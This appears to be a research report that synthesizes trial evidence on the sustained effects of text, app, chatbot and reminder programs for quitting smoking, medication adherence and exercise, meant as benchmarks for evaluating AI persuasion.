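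The estimate rests on four trials with 1,402 people. BMJ Group's *Phone apps nearly 3 times as good as no/basic support* reports 40 more abstainers in every 1,000 people, or 4 percentage points. Combined with the ratio, this implies an increase from about 2.2% to 6.2%. The result is a near tripling in relative terms, but the absolute increase is similar to those from the text programs. Chu and colleagues rated the evidence as low certainty and advised readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis for further research.

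This estimate is hard to reconcile with Cochrane's ratio of 1.00, although neither is precise enough to be conclusive. The comparators differed, since Cochrane included trials in which the control group received a simpler app. Apps also vary greatly and go out of date quickly, so they may not have one typical effect.

A large trial tested whether a quit-smoking app called iCanQuit could outperform another, QuitGuide. iCanQuit uses acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches smokers to notice a craving and let it pass instead of fighting it. QuitGuide follows US clinical guidelines and teaches smokers to avoid whatever prompts them to smoke. According to *Smoking Cessation Smartphone App Use Over Time*, participants had smoked at least five cigarettes a day for the past year and wanted to quit within 30 days.

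*Can an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy-Based Smartphone App Help Individuals* reports the main result for 2,415 adults from all 50 US states. After 12 months, 28.2% of the iCanQuit group and 21.1% of the QuitGuide group had quit, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. The odds ratio was 1.49, with an interval of 1.22 to 1.83.

iCanQuit might have shown a larger advantage if it had been compared with no help at all. The trial's quit rates are not rates of verified continuous abstinence, so it is weaker evidence of strictly sustained quitting than txt2stop, despite its longer follow-up. The trial still shows that a program's content can make a difference when both groups use a similar device and have a similar aim.

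### Chatbots

Chatbots resemble the AI models under evaluation more closely than scheduled texts do, but there is much less evidence on whether they produce lasting change. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of six trials in which chatbots raised the odds of quitting by 66%. Those chatbots predate generative AI and used fixed rules to choose prewritten replies. The largest trial, by Perski and colleagues, compared versions of the Smoke Free app with and without a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists 57,214 participants for this trial but describes the outcome as short-term quitting, so it provides little evidence about sustained change.

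QuitBot has the most developed body of evidence. It guides smokers through 42 days of two- to three-minute conversations. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, 2024) reports a pilot trial comparing it with SmokefreeTXT, the US National Cancer Institute's text program. At the three-month follow-up, among people who had viewed all 42 days of content, 63% of QuitBot users and 38.5% of SmokefreeTXT users reported not smoking in the past 30 days.

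That 24-point gap would be an extraordinary effect, but the comparison leaves out everyone who didn't finish. People who complete a six-week program are probably more determined to quit than those who drop out, and the two programs may have retained different kinds of people. The analysis included 62 QuitBot users and 117 SmokefreeTXT users. If the original groups were about the same size, a smaller share of QuitBot users finished, so those who did were a more select group and random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison.

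The pilot also did not test a large language model. Users were frustrated that QuitBot could not answer their open-ended questions, so the developers later added a library of 11,000 questions and answers, and a version of GPT-3.5 to handle questions the library did not cover. A full trial with 1,647 participants should give a much better estimate. *Full Scale Randomized Trial of an Innovative Conversational Agent for Smoking Cessation* listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting in May 2026, and the results do not appear to have been published.

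Abroms tested a more recent model by adding BeFreeBot, a chatbot that uses GPT-4o, to a 30-day text-message program. After four weeks, seven of 23 participants (30%) reported not smoking in the past week. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 51%. More importantly, the study had no control group, so we cannot tell how many of the seven would have stopped anyway. The study was meant to test whether smokers would use the chatbot, and 16 of the 23 did.

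A randomized trial of the same chatbot was due to finish in January 2026. It planned to enroll 150 people and compare texts plus the chatbot with texts alone (Veeva, *ChatGPT supported text messaging program for smoking cessation*). The main outcome is the longest period without a cigarette at the one-month follow-up (trial listing on Syfrah, 2025), so even a clear success would not show whether people stayed off cigarettes after that.

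One trial found a large difference in verified abstinence with a chatbot, but human counselors were also involved, so the result doesn't show what an automated program can do alone. Pharmacy Daily (2026) reports that 46% of people who received messages from a counselor and a chatbot were abstinent at six months, against 36% of those who received only the usual treatment. All of them had recently quit, so the program had to prevent relapse rather than persuade anyone to stop.

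### The size of a sustained effect

Converting the main results to percentage points brings most of them closer together:

| Program and comparator | Outcome | Quit rate without and with the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2stop vs. occasional texts about the trial | Verified, continuous, 6 months | 4.9% → 10.7% | 5.8 points |
| American text program vs. control | Verified, repeated point prevalence, 6 months | 5.0% → 11.1% | 6.1 points |
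| Happy Quit vs. one unrelated text a week | Verified, continuous, 24 weeks | 1.9% → 6.4% | 4.4 points |
| MiQuit and leaflet vs. leaflet | Verified, continuous, to late pregnancy | 2.0% → 5.4% | 3.4 points |
| Texts vs. minimal support, 13 trials | Strictest available, 6 months or more | about 5.5% → 8.5% | 3 points |
| Apps vs. little or no support, 4 trials | Continuous, 6 months | about 2.2% → 6.2% | 4 points |
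| Vaping texts vs. little or no support, 2 trials | Cessation, 6 months or more | 22% → 29% | 7 points |
| iCanQuit vs. another app | Quit rate, 12 months | 21.1% → 28.2% | 7.1 points |

A reasonable estimate is that text-message programs raise the rate of sustained, verified quitting by 3 to 6 percentage points compared with little or no help, among smokers who mostly wanted to quit already. The lower end is a better estimate for the typical program, because the pooled result includes trials in which texts had little effect, while the upper end describes a successful program. Compared with other active support, the best estimate of the effect is close to zero, though only two trials made that comparison.

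This range applies to quitting smoking, which only 2% to 5% of people in the verified trials' comparison groups managed. For an easier behavior with a baseline of 50%, txt2stop's odds ratio of about 2.3 would raise the rate to 70%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

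## Repeated compliance: trials of taking medication

Taking medication differs from quitting smoking because the patient has usually agreed to it already and has nothing to give up. But she must repeat a small act every day, often for years. Doctors call this adherence. *Digital interventions in medication adherence* (Moon and Walsh, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of patients do not take their medication as prescribed.

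Patients may miss doses unintentionally because they forget or misunderstand the instructions. Others deliberately stop taking a drug because they dislike its side effects or doubt that they need it, and some can't afford the next packet. A reminder can help patients who forget, but it doesn't give patients a reason to resume a drug they chose to stop, or help them pay for it. Adherence trials therefore mostly measure how well messages help people do what they already accept, which requires less persuasion than most of the acts that worry AI evaluators.

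The baseline is also much higher than for quitting, since around half of patients or more already adhere.

### What each measure records

Researchers rarely watch anyone swallow a tablet. They use substitutes, each with its own weakness:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Answers to questions about missed doses | Patients forget lapses or give the answer they think the researcher wants |
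| Pill count | Tablets left in the packet | Patients can throw tablets away or leave packets at home |
| Electronic bottle | The time of each opening | Opening a bottle is not taking a dose, and the device may itself act as a reminder |
| Pharmacy refills | Days for which the patient had a supply | Patients may collect tablets and not take them, or buy them elsewhere |

Self-report is the most common way to measure whether people take their medication. *Exploring mHealth interventions for medication management*, a review of 319 studies, found that 66% used self-report, 50% used refill data and 30% used electronic monitoring, with some studies using more than one.

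Overreporting does little harm to a comparison if both groups exaggerate equally, but it can bias the result if one group exaggerates more, perhaps because daily messages have taught its members the right answer. Self-reports and physical evidence diverged in *Digital Health Support for Cataract Surgery*, which compared printed instructions and checklists with an app for patients using eye drops after surgery. Self-reported adherence was 97% with paper and 73% with the app. But when researchers weighed the returned bottles, they found that the two groups had used similar amounts, and the paper group had slightly more antibiotic left over.

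Researchers must also choose whether to report the average share of days on which patients have tablets or the share of patients who count as adherent. Suppose a program raises 10 of every 100 patients from having tablets on 75% of days to having them on 85%, and does nothing for the other 90. The average share of days covered rises by 1 percentage point, which is a difference in means. If researchers count patients as adherent when they have tablets on more than 80% of days, the usual cut-off, the share of adherent patients rises by 10 percentage points, which is a risk difference.

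### The early estimate

The best-known figure comes from a meta-analysis by Thakkar and colleagues (2016), which combined 16 randomized trials of text messages in 2,742 patients with chronic diseases. *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful*, an overview of text-message programs, reports that the pooled odds ratio for adherence was 2.11, with a confidence interval of 1.52 to 2.93. If half of patients adhere without messages, that odds ratio raises the share to about 68%, a gain of 18 percentage points. The interval corresponds to gains of about 10 to 25 points.

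An effect of that size would be several times larger than the gain from stop-smoking texts, but the trials were short and averaged only about 170 patients each. Maddison, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *An Intervention to Improve Medication Adherence in People With Heart Disease (Text4HeartII)* that nine of the 16 trials relied mainly on self-report. Four used electronic bottles.

INTERACT, one of these early trials, randomly assigned 303 patients on blood-pressure or cholesterol drugs to receive texts or no texts (Wald, Bestwick and colleagues, 2014, *Randomised Trial of Text Messaging on Adherence to Cardiovascular Preventive Treatment*). The texts came daily for two weeks, on alternate days for the next two weeks, and then weekly until the end of the sixth month. Each text asked patients to reply whether they had taken their medication, so the program checked on them as well as reminding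 them.

### The Nudge trial

The American trial Nudge was more than three times the size of those 16 trials combined, and it used pharmacy records. *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* (Ho, Glorioso and colleagues) reports that the trial enrolled 9,501 patients of three health systems who were at least a week late in refilling a heart-related prescription. The researchers wrote to 13,444 people, about a tenth of whom opted out, and enrolled the others if they had a late refill.

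A computer assigned patients to four groups. One received plain refill reminders, and another received reminders written with techniques from behavioral science. A third received the behavioral reminders plus a chatbot that used fixed messages to ask about common obstacles to taking medication. The fourth received usual care and no study texts. The program texted patients only when they were late to refill, sent up to five messages over ten days, and stopped once they refilled.

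The outcome was the share of days in the following year on which the patient had a supply:

| Group | Days covered over 12 months | Adjusted difference from usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 60.6% | – |
| Plain reminder | 62.0% | 2.2 points (0.3 to 4.2) |
| Behavioral reminder | 62.3% | 2.0 points (0.1 to 3.9) |
| Behavioral reminder and chatbot | 63.0% | 2.3 points (0.4 to 4.2) |

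None of the differences was statistically significant after Ho and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons, and they concluded that the texts did not improve adherence at 12 months. An effect of about 2 points is still the best single estimate. The agreement between the three text groups supports it less than three independent results would, because all three were compared with the same group. If adherence in that group was low by chance, all three differences would be too high.

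The chatbot group did about as well as the group that received plain reminders, so neither the behavioral wording nor the scripted conversation seems to have changed many people's behavior.

In an analysis added after seeing the main result, Ho and colleagues found that the text groups were ahead by 4.8 to 5.6 points over the first three months, and these differences were significant. The advantage then shrank because coverage in the usual-care group rose from 56.2% at three months to 60.6% at twelve, while coverage in the plain-reminder group barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.0%. If these figures are averages over the whole period to each date, patients who received texts gained about five days of medication each in the first three months and about three more in the next nine.

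The typical first refill gap lasted 9 or 10 days with texts and 15 without, which fits this account. Many patients who received a reminder would probably have refilled anyway, only slightly later.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger difference. Patients who replied to the texts had 15 points more days covered than those who never replied, after adjusting for differences such as age and illness. Despite the paper's title, this difference isn't an effect of the messages, because patients chose whether to reply. Even those who replied "STOP" to leave the program were almost 10 points ahead of those who never replied. Like the smokers who finished QuitBot's program, the patients who replied were probably different to begin with.

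### Other large or objective trials

TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial of 1,424 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency, tested weekly messages about medication and healthy living. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* reports no effect on adherence at 12 months and suggests that frequent reminders may have led to fatigue. The trial relied on self-report, which makes the null result especially informative. Patients had little room to improve on some drugs, since 95% of patients in each group said they were taking their statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug.

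The Text4HeartII trial in New Zealand found a lower rate of medication adherence among patients who were sent text messages. Maddison and colleagues assigned 306 heart patients to usual care, either alone or with daily texts for 24 weeks, and checked national dispensing records. At 24 weeks, 56.8% of the text group had collected enough of three types of medication, compared with 68.6% of the control group. At one year, the rates were 54.2% and 67.9%.

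These results don't establish that the texts made patients less likely to take their tablets. The interval for the first difference runs from about 1 to 23 points, and blood-pressure drugs account for most of that difference. Dispensing records also don't show whether a patient stopped taking a drug or a doctor changed the prescription. But the result does rule out a benefit close to 18 points in that setting. Of the 138 patients who answered, 134 would recommend the program to others, although only 19 said it had led them to take their medication regularly.

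*Digital messaging to support control for type 2 diabetes (StAR2D)* tested four texts a week for a year among 1,186 people in South Africa and Malawi. The share who collected more than 80% of their medication was slightly higher among those who got the texts, but the risk ratio of 1.11 had an interval of 0.84 to 1.47, which includes no effect. Another of the longer trials, run earlier in the same research program, improved both adherence and blood pressure compared with texts that gave no health information, according to *Mobile Messaging Support Versus Usual Care for People With Type 2 Diabetes*.

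The largest recent trial, ADHERE-ASCVD, measured a single refill. It was published in August 2026 and covered 20,604 Californians who had fallen behind with their statins. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills*, 14.4% of those who received a new text or email refilled within 14 days, compared with 12% of those who received only the pharmacy's standard reminder. The researchers then randomly assigned patients who hadn't refilled to receive a second reminder or none. The second reminder raised the refill rate by 2.6 percentage points.

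The second message raised refills by about as much as the first, whereas more frequent texts brought no benefit in smoking trials. A refill is a single task, and another prompt may reach the patient at a better moment. Changing the channel made no clear difference. HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD* reports that over 28 days, 24.9% of patients who received any outreach refilled, compared with 21.2% of those who received none. Nobody yet knows whether that difference of almost 4 percentage points lasts. In an editorial quoted by Epocrates, the cardiologist Luke Laffin doubts that such light outreach can produce lasting improvement among the many high-risk patients who remain nonadherent.

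### Adherence apps

Reviews of apps from 2025 and 2026 look more encouraging, mainly because they count favorable trials. More than 85% of the 319 studies in the scoping review reported a benefit. *Impact of mHealth on Medication Adherence in Older Adults with Chronic Diseases* found a significant benefit in six of eight studies. Such counts are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Among adolescents with HIV, for example, five of seven studies of text messages were positive, yet the pooled difference was only 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

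*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Mobile Apps on Medication Adherence for Chronic Conditions* (Lanke, Trimm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 randomized trials, the largest with 412 participants. Adherence was higher with the app in all 14 trials, significantly so in 10, and 11 trials used self-report. Because the trials used different scales, the review pooled them in separate sets. In three trials that used an eight-item questionnaire, the average gain was 0.57 points on its scale, which can't be converted directly into a share of patients. The only pooled result in percentage points was a gain of 18.85, with an interval of 2 to 36, from just two trials: a 12-month trial with electronic monitoring and a four-month trial with self-report.

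Effects measured objectively are not always small. *Effectiveness of Mobile Apps in Improving Medication Adherence*, a review of apps for kidney patients, describes a trial of Perx, an app that turns taking medication into a game. Adherence measured by pill count was higher with the app, with an interval of 2 to 24 points at six months and 1 to 20 at twelve. In another trial in the review, blood tests showed no benefit from a reminder app paired with a smartwatch.

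The most extreme result comes from *Effectiveness of M-Health Interventions to Improve Medication Adherence in People with Schizophrenia*. In one trial, average adherence over 12 months was 77.7% with an app linked to a hardware monitor and 23.4% without it, a difference of 54 percentage points. Tracking each dose adds supervision to the messages, so this result is a poor guide to the effect of messages alone. The same problem affects an AI app for stroke patients that used a phone camera to confirm each dose. In a trial of 28 people, Moon and Walsh report adherence of 100% with the app and 50% without it.

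### Why the later effects are smaller

Chance doesn't explain the gap. At Nudge's baseline of about 61%, Thakkar's odds ratio would predict a gain of about 16 percentage points, or 9 at the bottom of its interval. The largest effect compatible with Nudge's intervals is about 4 points. The comparison is rough because Nudge averaged days instead of counting people, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

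Fading has the most direct support, because Nudge shows it within one trial, with the same patients and records. Moon and Walsh also find that effects tend to be short-lived or to end with the program. But fading accounts for only about 3 points, and even in the first three months, Nudge's effect was less than a third of the early estimate.

Self-report probably inflated some early results, though the evidence for this is less clear than critics often assume. TEXTMEDS used self-report and found no benefit. The pilot for Text4HeartII found a self-reported benefit that did not later appear in pharmacy records. But self-reported results in the full trial also tended to be worse with the texts, so the choice of measure alone can't explain the whole difference between the pilot and the full trial.

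Small trials probably contribute to this. Nudge's researchers calculated that they needed only 476 patients to detect a 10-point difference, but a trial of that size would usually miss a 2-point effect. Counting only the significant results would therefore exaggerate the usual effect, as in the smoking trials.

The programs and patients also differed. Nudge sent nothing until a patient was late, whereas INTERACT asked for regular replies. But Text4HeartII sent messages every day and StAR2D sent four a week, so intensity can't be the main explanation. Patients in TEXTMEDS and Text4HeartII already had support and high adherence, which may have left little room for improvement. That explanation doesn't fit Nudge, whose patients lacked a supply of medication on about 40% of days. Forgetting may not have been the main obstacle for many of them.

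### The range by type of measure

| Measure | Source | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly self-report, short trials | Thakkar and colleagues | about +18 points, from an assumed 50% |
| Self-report, 12 months | TEXTMEDS | −3 to 0 points, depending on the drug |
| Pill count, 6 and 12 months | Perx | about +13 and +10 points (midpoints of the intervals) |
| Electronic monitor, 12 months | Schizophrenia trial | +54 points |
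| Refill within 14 and 28 days | ADHERE-ASCVD | +2.4 and +3.7 points |
| Refill records, 3 and 12 months | Nudge | about +5 and +2 points of days covered |
| Refill records, 24 and 52 weeks | Text4HeartII | −12 and −14 points |

The best estimates for automated messages alone come from the large trials with refill records, which found an effect of 2 to 5 percentage points, with the lower figure more likely after a year. The self-reported and electronically monitored results vary too widely to give a typical value. An evaluator who treated the 18-point estimate as typical could dismiss an AI model that moved 10 people in every 100 to act, even though that would be at least twice the effect of reminders in the largest trials.

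## Change by degrees: trials of exercise apps

Exercise trials measure how much more active people become, rather than a yes-or-no outcome like quitting smoking, because almost everyone already walks a little. The usual outcomes are steps per day and minutes per week of moderate-to-vigorous activity, which begins at about the effort of a brisk walk. Most people take roughly 1,000 steps in 10 minutes at that pace, according to *The effects of step-count monitoring interventions on physical activity* (Chaudhry, Wahlich and colleagues, 2020).

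As in the medication trials, an average gain doesn't show how many people changed, and most reviews of exercise programs report only the average.

### How much activity the programs add

The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic umbrella review and meta-meta-analysis of eHealth and mHealth interventions* (Singh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 47 earlier meta-analyses of programs for exercise, diet and sleep, covering 507 randomized trials and 206,873 adults. The programs used apps, websites and text messages, and the control groups received nothing, usual care or something unrelated. When the programs ended, participants were taking 1,329 more steps a day than controls (95% confidence interval 594 to 2,066) and doing 55 more minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week (14 to 96).

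These figures are less reliable than one would expect from the number of participants. Singh and colleagues rated 57% of the underlying reviews as critically low in quality, and only five of the 47 meta-analyses contributed to the step count. Total physical activity rose by 45 minutes a week, which is less than the rise in moderate-to-vigorous activity alone. The more likely explanation is that the two averages come from different sets of trials, though people may instead have swapped gentle activity for harder exercise.

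The comparisons between types of program are weaker still. Programs delivered only through websites added 2,185 steps a day, against 911 for those delivered only through apps. But 2,185 is also the gain for people with overweight or obesity, compared with about 1,000 in the general population. The matching website and overweight figures probably come from the same meta-analysis, and they don't show whether the website or the type of participant made the difference.

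Many digital programs also include a human coach or an exercise class, so *Systematic review and meta analysis of standalone digital behavior change interventions* (Lee and Park, 2025) covered only programs without such additions. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as a significant small-to-moderate effect on physical activity.

Zeng and colleagues found a smaller effect, a standardized difference of 0.14 at the end of the program, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.281. They suggest the effect was smaller because they included only trials that measured activity again later.

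Activity trackers seem to have a larger effect, at least at first. Chaudhry and colleagues reviewed trials of pedometers, wristbands and step-counting phone apps, and accepted only objectively measured step counts. In the 32 trials that reported change from each person's starting level, people with a tracker increased their daily steps by 1,126 more than controls did within the first four months.

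Simple pedometers outperformed newer wristbands and apps by about 830 steps, and programs with counseling or incentives did worse than those without them. Neither comparison was randomized, so researchers may, for example, have offered counseling to people who found exercise harder. Still, the results don't support the idea that more elaborate programs change behavior more.

The estimate from Zeng and colleagues is the better starting point for comparison with an AI model that talks to people. Most of the programs in their review were websites that set goals, gave feedback and helped users make plans, whereas a tracker works largely by showing people a number.

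### From a standardized difference to steps

To turn a standardized difference into steps, an evaluator multiplies it by a standard deviation. Mönninghoff, Kramer and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Effectiveness of mHealth Physical Activity Interventions*, pooled 117 trials of programs that used trackers, phones or other mobile devices. For walking, the standardized difference at the end of the program was 0.46. They converted it using a single trial with a low risk of bias, and their results imply a standard deviation of about 3,404 steps:

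0.46 × 3,404 = 1,566 steps a day

Using the standard deviation from another trial would have given a different answer. *Does physical activity counselling enhance the effects of a pedometer-based intervention* reports step counts for 79 people in *Walking for Wellbeing in the West*, a pedometer trial. Before the program, the standard deviation was 3,047 steps, which would turn 0.46 into about 1,400 steps. Twelve weeks later, the standard deviation for the same people had grown to 4,136, which would give about 1,900 steps. Some of them had increased their walking much more than others.

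In *Wearable Devices to Improve Physical Activity and Reduce Sedentary Behaviour* (2024), Longhini, Marzaro and colleagues report a median gain of 1,312 steps across reviews of wearable devices, with the middle half of the results between 627 and 1,854. Where a review gave only a standardized difference, they multiplied it by the standard deviation of the control group in the review's largest trial to convert it to steps. Some of the spread may therefore reflect which trial happened to be largest in each review.

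Given a standard deviation of 3,404 steps, the effect of 0.14 for standalone programs equals about 480 steps, or five minutes of walking, a day. This figure is only a rough guide to scale. Zeng and colleagues caution against converting their own result this way because it combines step counts with questionnaires and minutes of exercise.

The logistic formula allows a rough comparison with the smoking trials. A standardized difference of 0.46 corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.3, about the same as txt2stop's, and 0.14 corresponds to 1.29. Txt2stop's odds ratio would raise a baseline of 50% to 70%, while an odds ratio of 1.29 would raise it to 56%.

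Effects also vary widely from trial to trial. *Interventions Using Wearable Physical Activity Trackers Among Adults With Cardiometabolic Conditions* reports an average standardized difference of 0.72, but its prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new trial would probably fall, runs from −0.72 to 2.16. Almost any effect an AI model had would fall within that range.

Differences between participants explain some of this variation. Mönninghoff and colleagues found a standardized difference for walking of 0.20 among healthy people, 0.44 among people with an illness and 0.59 among those at risk because they were inactive, older or overweight. Volunteers in an AI experiment are more likely to resemble the healthy group, so a benchmark based mostly on patients would be too high.

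### After the program ends

Reviews that followed people for longer mostly found that about half of the early gain, or somewhat less, remained:

| Review and outcome | Early effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mönninghoff and colleagues, walking | 0.46 at program end | 0.25 about 14 months after | 54% |
| Mönninghoff and colleagues, moderate-to-vigorous activity | 0.28 at program end | 0.19 about 14 months after | 68% |
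| Chaudhry and colleagues, steps per day | 1,126 within 4 months of starting | 464 after 1 year | 41% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, steps per day | 1,126 within 4 months of starting | 434 after 3 to 4 years | 39% |
| Zeng and colleagues, any activity | 0.14 at program end | 0.13 more than 6 months after | 93%, very uncertain |

Chaudhry and colleagues measured time from the start of the trial, and most of their programs lasted about three months, so their one-year figure describes people roughly nine months after the program ended. The gain in walking seems to have fallen sharply between six months, when it was still 1,050 steps, and one year. But the figures for different dates come from different sets of trials, so some of the apparent decline may reflect differences between the programs. Twenty-three trials reported results within four months, 13 at one year and only three at three to four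 years.

Only eight of the 117 trials in the review by Mönninghoff and colleagues followed people for more than six months after the program ended. When the reviewers excluded trials with a high risk of bias, the later effects were no longer statistically significant. Some participants had also kept their trackers, so researchers were not always measuring effects that lasted without support.

The high share for Zeng and colleagues is weak evidence that the effects of standalone programs last. The interval around their later estimate runs from just below zero to 0.26, so the effect could have disappeared or nearly doubled. They found no clear decline over time, but an effect this small could halve without their 13 trials detecting it. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* reports a similar older estimate, 0.11, for internet programs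 at least six months after they ended.

Even the follow-up figure from the largest synthesis rests on little evidence. Singh and colleagues report a later gain of 752 steps, with an interval of −147 to 1,651. Those numbers almost exactly match a result in *Effects of Mobile Health App Interventions on Sedentary Time*, which combined two trials in older adults. One trial found a gain of 3,013 steps at six months and the other found 332 at twelve, so the average describes neither well.

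An effect can also disappear while a program is still running. *Long-Term Effects of an Internet-Mediated Pedometer-Based Walking Program* describes a year-long trial in people with chronic lung disease. The difference in walking between the program and control groups was largest in month 4 and close to zero from month 8 onward. In every month, people in the program walked more than they had at the start, so a study without a control group would have missed the disappearance of the effect.

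### Short programs and long ones

Short programs show larger effects than long ones, as we would expect if effects fade during a program. *Effects of the '10,000 Steps Duesseldorf' intervention promoting physical activity* cites a meta-analysis of 28 tracker trials in which programs of up to 12 weeks added 1,358 steps a day and longer ones added 522. *Lifestyle eHealth and mHealth Interventions for Children and Adolescents* (Singh, 2025) reports a similar pattern in young people, with larger effects on moderate-to-vigorous activity in programs shorter than eight weeks.

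Novelty is probably part of the reason, but short trials may also overstate the effects. Chaudhry and colleagues saw signs that journals had favored small, short trials with positive results. Mönninghoff and colleagues identified three trials with unusually large effects. Two lasted only four weeks, and in the third, the participants were based on the researchers' campus and followed the program unusually closely.

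An evaluator who measures an AI model's effect within days should compare it with these early results, because ordinary initial enthusiasm could look like exceptional influence when compared with the one-year figures.

### Losing users and losing the effect

A shrinking average effect can mean that a program has become less effective or that people have stopped using it. Suppose an app adds 2,000 steps a day for anyone who uses it. If only a quarter of participants still use it after a year, the average gain across everyone assigned to it falls to 500 steps, even though the app works as well as before for those who still use it. The average would also be 500 if everyone kept using the app but each person's gain had fallen to 500 steps.

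People can easily abandon an exercise app, but they may open a general-purpose chatbot every day for work or company. If the apps' effects decline mostly because people stop using them, exercise trials could underestimate how long such a chatbot's influence would last. If the messages themselves become less effective, regular use would do little to prolong that influence.

The trials rarely let anyone tell these explanations apart. Zeng and colleagues found that researchers recorded use in many ways, such as logins, completed lessons or days wearing a device, and often didn't say whether participants could still open the app after the program ended. They conclude that the small effects may be due to weak programs, falling use or both.

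In one trial, 28% of the people assigned to the programs never started and another 17% didn't finish, so it provides little evidence about the effect on people who took part fully. That trial supplied about two-thirds of the weight in the two-year estimate by Chaudhry and colleagues, a gain of only 121 steps that was not statistically significant.

Participants can also leave the study itself. Researchers studying smoking can count missing people as smokers, but a missing step count has no equally obvious substitute. Leaving these people out can exaggerate the gain. Mönninghoff and colleagues judged 42 of the 117 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias from missing participants.

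### How measurement changes behavior

Measuring how much people walk, whether by device or questionnaire, can itself make them walk more, an effect called measurement reactivity. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* (König, Pasko and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two possible causes: getting a new device and knowing that researchers are watching. A device that displays a step count also gives its wearer feedback, a technique that exercise programs use deliberately.

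The measured effect of an exercise app depends partly on the device the control group wears. Suppose a visible step counter adds 600 steps a day and a program's messages add another 400. Compared with people who have no visible counter, the whole program adds 1,000 steps. If the controls also wear a visible counter, the difference falls to 400, because they gain the counter's 600 steps too.

A sealed step counter gives wearers no feedback, but they still know they are being watched. If that awareness raises walking equally in both groups, it cancels out. However, controls who put on an unfamiliar device for one test week may make a special effort, while people who have worn a tracker for months may barely notice another. The trial would then understate the program's effect.

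Recent studies suggest that observation alone has little effect on how active adults are. *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep* found no sign that people are more active when they know a device is monitoring them. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, people wore a monitor and also answered repeated questions about their recent activity. Their measured activity changed little during the study, but without a record from before the monitoring began, researchers can't rule out that they raised it on the first day and kept it there.

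These findings are consistent with the tracker trials, because research monitors usually hide the count from the wearer, while a pedometer shows it all day and often comes with a goal. The early gain is therefore more likely to have come from feedback and goals than from being observed. If an AI experiment asked participants in both groups to log their spending or exercise for several weeks, the logging would give them similar feedback and could make the model's effect look smaller than it would be in ordinary life.

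## What personalization and conversation add

Many of the programs described so far sent everyone much the same messages. An AI model can adapt each reply to the person it is talking with. If that makes messages much more effective, trials of generic messages set too low a benchmark for AI. Evaluators need to know how much larger the effect of a personalized program is than that of a similar program with generic messages. Trials that compare personalized messages with no messages don't isolate this difference, because their results also include the effect of receiving any messages at all.

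### Four kinds of personalization

Researchers use the word "personalization" for at least four things. Suppose a program encourages a woman named Ana to walk more:

- Inserting details puts facts about her into a standard text, such as her name or yesterday's step count.
- Tailoring uses her answers to a questionnaire. If she reports that she never finds time to walk, she gets more messages about planning.
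- Timing delivers a message when she can act on it, for instance after an hour at her desk on a dry day.
- Learning changes later messages according to what she did after earlier ones.

Tailoring has been studied the longest. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, pooled 18 randomized trials in people with or at risk of a long-term illness. Tailored messages raised physical activity by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no messages, but by only 0.16 compared with general health information. Hao and colleagues counted many things as tailoring, from using a person's name to giving feedback on their exercise, and found no strong evidence that any one strategy worked better than the others.

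An older review, *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, found an even sharper contrast. Tailored messages significantly outperformed a control condition without exercise messages in all six studies that compared the two, but significantly outperformed generic exercise messages in only one of six.

### How a program learns which message to send

Reinforcement learning is a method in which software chooses an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its later choices to increase that number. Most of the exercise and medication programs that use it choose from a fixed library of messages. Suppose Ana's program has two, one about planning a walk and one about the benefits of walking. A single round has four parts:

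- State: it is a weekday, and Ana walked little yesterday.
- Action: on similar days in the past, her steps were 4% above her usual level after the planning message (the average of 20 days) and 6% above it after the benefits message (the average of four days). The program usually sends the message with the higher average, but one day in five it picks at random, so that it keeps collecting evidence about both. Today it sends the benefits message.
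- Reward: Ana walks 5,500 steps in the next 24 hours instead of her usual 5,000, so the reward is (5,500 − 5,000) / 5,000, or 10%.
- Update: the new average for the benefits message is 6 + (10 − 6)/5, or 6.8%.

On the next such day the program sends the benefits message again, but Ana has a cold and walks only 4,000 steps. The reward is −20%, and the average falls to 6.8 + (−20 − 6.8)/6, or about 2.3%. The program now favors the planning message, although the benefits message did not cause her cold.

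A program learns slowly from one person because many things besides its messages affect what she does. If Ana's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, and one message adds 200 more steps a day than the other, the program would need about 1,570 days with each message to tell them apart reliably. Designers therefore often pool data from many users, and the software mainly learns which messages suit people like Ana. A program that received its reward within minutes, such as a purchase at the end of a chat, could collect evidence much faster.

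### Isolating the effect of one message

When a program learns which messages to send to whom, its own records are poor evidence of whether the messages work, because the program decides who gets which message. In REINFORCE, a trial of texts for people with diabetes, patients took their medication on 91% of the days when the text told them how well they had done in the past week, and on 76% of the days when the text was positively worded. The feedback may have helped, or the program may have sent it mostly to patients who were already taking their medication.

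A micro-randomized trial avoids this problem because software randomly decides, many times for each participant, whether to send a message. Occasions with and without a message are therefore alike on average in weather, mood and everything else. If people average 290 steps in the half hour after a message and 250 in the half hour after a decision not to send one, the message adds an average of 40 steps.

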